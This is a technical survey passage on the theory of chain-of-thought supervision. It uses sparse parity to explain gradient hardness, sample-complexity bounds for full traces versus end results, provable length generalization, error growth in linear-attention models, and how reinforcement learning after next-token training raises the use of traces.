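The main difficulty is that the learner does not know which bits determine the answer. If the answer is the parity of 16 bits in a 50-bit input, there are about 4.9 trillion possible sets of 16, and a nearly correct set predicts the answer no better than guessing. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 3 matches the parity of bits 1 and 4 on exactly half of all inputs.

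This leaves the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust each weight, with almost no information. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity y is a product of bits, and let f(x) be the network's output. With a squared loss, the only part of the gradient for a weight w that depends on the right answer is proportional to:

average over inputs of y · g(x), where g(x) = ∂f(x)/∂w

This average measures how strongly g correlates with the correct parity. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of g with all N candidates add up to at most the average of g². g's correlation with a typical candidate is therefore at most about 1/√N of the size of g. With 4.9 trillion candidates, that is one part in 2.2 million, and a learner would need trillions of random examples to detect it.

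Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, turned this into a theorem about finite training sets. It covers any model with gradients of reasonable size, as long as the relevant bits make up a fixed fraction of the input. If the model receives only average gradients with a tiny, worst-case error, no polynomial number of training steps on the final value is enough to learn the parity. The theorem does not cover methods that treat examples individually, such as Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for simultaneous equations. Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits from about as many examples as there are bits, so the data contain enough information to learn the parity.

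In their positive result, Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update with teacher forcing. They combine the relevant bits in pairs, and training supplies a label for every pair. With 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair gives 1, the second gives 0, and these two results give 1. The first label depends on only two of the 50 bits, which leaves 1,225 possible pairs. The network's output also contains a term close to the square of the average input. Squaring an average produces the product of every pair of bits, so the correct pair stands out in the first gradient. Without teacher forcing, a logarithmic number of updates is enough if the network uses extra data to check its intermediate steps.

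The architecture makes the task easier because a fixed function already computes the parity of two bits, and the network only has to learn which positions to attend to. Each step of the trace has its own attention weights, so a longer trace would need weights that were never trained. The theorem therefore explains why step labels help at a trained length, but it does not apply to longer chains or to a large model that must also learn the two-bit rule. It also doesn't cover a network that predicts all the steps in parallel or predicts its own hidden states.

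### How much data a longer trace needs

Training can also be hard because it requires too many examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this problem in general terms in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A generator f reads a string, adds the next token to it, and repeats this until it has added T tokens, the last of which is the answer. If each token records one application of a rule, T is the chain length K. The learner knows a class of possible generators and sees either full traces or only questions and answers.

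The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension, d, measures this for generators that output 0 or 1. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a generator for every possible combination of outputs. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows at most like:

with full traces: d · log T

with end results only: d · T

Both bounds come from counting the ways the class can label a set of inputs. A class with VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most about Nᵈ ways, and the data needed grows with the logarithm of that number. A set of m traces contains m · T next-token examples, and the logarithm of (m · T)ᵈ includes the term d · log T. With end results only, the count has to include every string the generator might have written on the way to the result. There are about 2ᵀ such strings per question, and the logarithm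 of (m · 2ᵀ)ᵈ includes a term proportional to d · T.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes log T from the bound for traces. It also proves that, with end results only, the data needed can grow at essentially any rate from constant to linear in T. Its example of linear growth shows why traces help. Each generator contains a hidden sequence of bits. If the input matches the beginning of that sequence, the generator outputs the next hidden bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose the hidden sequence starts with 000 and T = 3. The end result is then the fourth hidden bit for input 0, the fifth for 00 and the sixth for 000. These bits are independent, so a learner given only end results needs all three. The full trace for 000 consists of the same three bits, so a learner given traces needs only that one.

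Hanneke and colleagues get slower growth by restricting where the hidden sequence can contain a 1. If the allowed positions are spaced like the square numbers, the data needed grows like √T. They also prove that no single measure of the same kind as VC dimension can both identify all the classes with slower-than-linear growth and bound how much data they need.

Their bound for traces contains an extra factor, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than d. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed it in November 2026:

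| Result | Full traces | End results only |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | d · log T | at most d · T |
| Hanneke and colleagues, 2026 | about d × dual VC dimension, for any T | anything from constant to linear in T |
| Altabaa and colleagues, 2026 | d, for any T | – |

For binary tokens, no method can improve on d by more than a constant factor. Li had reached the best possible bound earlier in 2026, but with a method too slow to run. Altabaa and colleagues train several generators on random resamples of the traces and let them vote on each token. With a 5% chance of failure, the method uses 16 generators for T = 1,000 and 26 for T = 1,000,000. Voting helps because a single generator that fits every training trace may still make a mistake on a new one, and more steps give it more chances to. Li proved that some generators of this kind cannot avoid the log T factor. But different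 generators tend to fail at different steps, so at each step the majority can still be right. The combined generators can then label new questions to train a single generator, so the amount of unlabelled data depends on T instead of the amount of labelled data.

These bounds are surprising given the compounding-error formula, in which the chance of a fully correct chain falls with every step. Altabaa and colleagues count a trace as wrong if it contains even one wrong token, yet the number of training traces their bound requires does not grow with T, because longer traces also contain more labels.

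All these results assume that some generator in the class is exactly right and that each question has one correct answer or trace. They also assume that the learner can find generators that fit the training traces perfectly, which gradient descent may not do. They cover transformers only as one possible class of generators. Joshi and colleagues also proved that, if the class contains a finite number of generators, the data needed does not have to grow with T even when the learner sees only end results. Their bound is:

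examples needed ≤ (2/ε) · (log(number of generators) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the allowed error rate and δ is the allowed chance of failure. About 650 answers are enough to learn the parity of 16 bits out of 50 with an error rate of 10% and a failure chance of 5%. A learner would still have to search trillions of subsets or use a special method such as Gaussian elimination. So step labels on parity mainly reduce the computation needed, not the amount of data.

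*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also compares traces with end results, but in a setting where questions arrive one at a time and the learner tries to make few mistakes. Neither version of the theory compares traces with parallel multi-step targets or hidden-state objectives.

The bounds also use the same T in training and testing. Suppose one generator always writes the correct running parity, and another does so for ten steps and then writes only zeros. Both fit every ten-step trace perfectly, so no number of ten-step traces can show which one is right at step 11. The belief-state theorem for next-latent prediction also covers only sequences of a fixed length. To prove anything about longer chains, researchers need assumptions about the network or its training that exclude generators like the second one.

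### Rules that extend from two steps to many

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved such a result for tracking a changing state. The input gives a starting value x₀ and a list of actions, such as x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁) and x₃ = g₃(x₂), and the transformer writes the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order. Running parity has this form, with a starting value of 0 and the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 as the actions "flip", "keep", "flip" and "flip".

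To write each value, the one-layer transformer uses attention to find the current value and the next action in the text, then a feed-forward network to apply the action. Applying the action is the same task at every chain length, but finding the right value and action gets harder as the list of irrelevant actions grows.

Huang and colleagues trained the feed-forward part on one-step chains and then the attention part on two-step chains. They proved that the network can then handle chains of up to about Vᶜ steps, where V is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. They do not give a value for c. If it were one half, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would allow chains of roughly 100 steps.

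This holds when exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. Running parity meets this condition, since only "flip" turns 0 into 1 and only "keep" leaves 0 unchanged. (The theorem also requires the number of states to grow slowly with the vocabulary, so it does not strictly cover a two-state rule.)

Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups does not meet the condition. Of the 120 ways to rearrange the cups, 24 move the ball from the first cup to the second. During training, the network may attend partly to the wrong rearrangement and still get the right answer, because that rearrangement moves the ball to the same place. Training then does little to make attention more precise.

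This imprecision matters more as the list grows. Suppose an irrelevant action gets 1% of the attention in a short problem. If 100 irrelevant actions each get the same weight relative to the correct clauses, together they take about half of the attention. If the original share were 0.01%, they would take only about 1%. A similar dilution limited the trace network in the transitive-inference analysis by Tong and colleagues. For the cups, Huang and colleagues could prove only that the trained network handles chains twice as long as its training chains.

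The condition depends on what the trace records as well as on the actions. If the network wrote down the order of all five cups instead of the ball's position, exactly one rearrangement would lead from any order to any other. This suggests that a trace that records more of the state might extend to longer chains, although the researchers did not test this.

Repeated self-training can overcome the limit on the cups. The network answers problems twice as long as those in its current training set, trains on its own answers, and can then handle the next doubling. Going from two steps to 1,024 takes nine doublings. Huang and colleagues proved that this can continue up to the longest chain the vocabulary allows. In the algorithm they analysed, each self-training stage scores only the second answer in the chain, so the network mainly practises finding one action in a longer list. The method works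 because the network's answers at the doubled length are already almost all correct. If many were wrong, it would be training on wrong labels.

The experiments agree with the theory. For a six-state rule that meets the condition, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on chains much longer than those in training. For rearrangements of five items, accuracy fell soon after chains passed the training length, but several rounds of self-training extended the length at which the model stayed accurate.

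The theorem is the strongest evidence here that step labels can teach a rule beyond the practised length, but its setting is very specific. The transformer has no position encoding, so longer chains don't introduce untrained positions, and the researchers fixed most of its attention weights at zero. Accuracy is measured at each step with all the earlier answers correct, then averaged over the steps. The error per step is so small that whole chains could still come out right, but the score does not measure how the network performs when it runs on its own output. Large models have many layers and usually encode positions, and all their weights are trained together. There is no comparable proof for networks trained on multi-step or hidden-state targets, so the theorem cannot be used to rank those objectives against step labels.

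### When small errors fade and when they grow

A model that has learned a rule imperfectly may do well for a few steps and badly later. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, worked out how this depends on the amount of trace supervision. Their November 2026 analysis uses linear regression, in which the model sees L examples and has to estimate a list of D hidden numbers. The traces come from gradient descent, which starts from zero and repeatedly improves its estimate s:

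s(k+1) = s(k) − (η/L) · X · (Xᵀs(k) − y)

X and y are the examples, and η is the step size. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax. It trains on traces of K steps from M problems, with the correct current estimate as input and the next one as target. At test time, it runs for more than K steps, taking its own previous estimate as input. The states are vectors instead of words, so the setup resembles a looped network with a true label for every loop.

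The outcome depends on whether the total number of useful training steps, M(K − 1), exceeds D. The first step of each trace does not count because it always starts from zero, so it provides no information about how to use the current estimate. When the examples in each problem outnumber the hidden numbers, the model recovers exact gradient descent once M(K − 1) exceeds D, and can then continue beyond K steps. With D = 96, about 97 two-step traces would be enough, or 25 five-step traces.

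When each problem has fewer examples than hidden numbers, the model needs more traces, and adding them does not always help. As the amount of trace supervision increases, the long-run error goes through four stages:

1. it grows with the square of the number of steps;
2. it grows exponentially;
3. it stays bounded;
4. it matches the error of gradient descent itself.

A simple equation explains the first two. Let z be the part of the estimate that lies in one problematic direction. Each step multiplies it by r and adds a fixed amount b:

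z(t+1) = r · z(t) + b

If r = 1, earlier errors persist and each step adds another b, so z reaches 10b after 10 steps and 50b after 50. If r = 1.1, each step also enlarges the earlier errors, and z reaches about 16b after 10 steps and 1,164b after 50. With very few traces, the model hardly uses its current estimate, so errors accumulate without being amplified. With more traces, it starts to use the estimate but does so incorrectly, which amplifies earlier errors. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same rise and fall in error when they trained all the weights of a linear attention model and of an ordinary softmax attention model.

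A model trained on too few traces can therefore look accurate over the practised length and then fail badly, and a moderate increase in data can make this worse. The exact conditions apply when D, L and M are all very large, the step size is small, and all but one block of the model's weights are fixed. The prompt contains only the latest estimate, so its length stays constant, whereas a language model's written trace keeps growing. Numerical estimates can drift gradually, but a running parity is either right or wrong, and one error makes every later value wrong until a second error cancels it. The analysis varies the amount of step supervision but does not compare it with other objectives, so it cannot show whether final-answer training or a hidden-state loss would be more stable.

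### When worked examples are rare

Real training data may contain many bare answers and few full traces. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied such a mixture using the parity of all the bits in a string. A share p of the training examples listed every running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, a small transformer trained on next-token prediction still had chance-level accuracy after more than ten million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% within a few rounds.

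The transformer had already learned to write correct traces, but it rarely used them. When it sampled its outputs at random, it wrote a correct trace about 25% of the time and guessed the answer otherwise. When it always chose the most likely token, it stopped too early. The first token of a trace is the first bit. A short answer happens to match that bit half the time, so the first token equals the first bit with probability p + (1 − p)/2. Given such a token, the chances of the two continuations are:

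continue the trace: 2p / (1 + p)

stop: (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Continuing is more likely than stopping only if p is above one third. At p = 0.25, the chance of continuing is 40%, so the network stops after one token.

Rewards shift this balance toward traces. Traces are nearly always right and short guesses are right half the time, so if traces are a share p of all attempts, they make up 2p / (1 + p) of the rewarded ones. If the network learns to imitate the rewarded attempts, the share of traces rises from 25% to 40% after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three. Starting from 1%, it passes one third after six rounds. Kong and colleagues describe this selection effect for any useful move that a model already makes sometimes.

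Tsilivis and colleagues proved that next-token training followed by reinforcement learning takes a polynomial number of updates, provided that traces are not exponentially rare. The proof covers a model simpler than a transformer, with a separate linear predictor for each output position, and assumes rejection fine-tuning with a reward that checks the whole trace. In the transformer experiments, rewarding only the final answer also worked in most cases. But if reinforcement learning started too early, the outputs could become longer without becoming correct.

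Another theoretical result suggests that final-answer rewards can be effective. Altabaa and colleagues report that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in 2025 that rewarding final answers needs at most polynomially more data than rewarding each step.

The researchers saw the same pattern on five-digit multiplication and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems with few worked solutions. The theory does not explain some of the gains on the mathematics problems, since the model's later solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. It also does not cover other ways to use the rare traces, such as multi-step or hidden-state targets. On parity, the outputs grew from one token to 50, but the training data already contained 50-step traces and every test string had 50 bits. Reinforcement learning made the network use the full traces it had practised, and neither the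 proof nor the parity experiments addressed whether it could carry out a 51st step.
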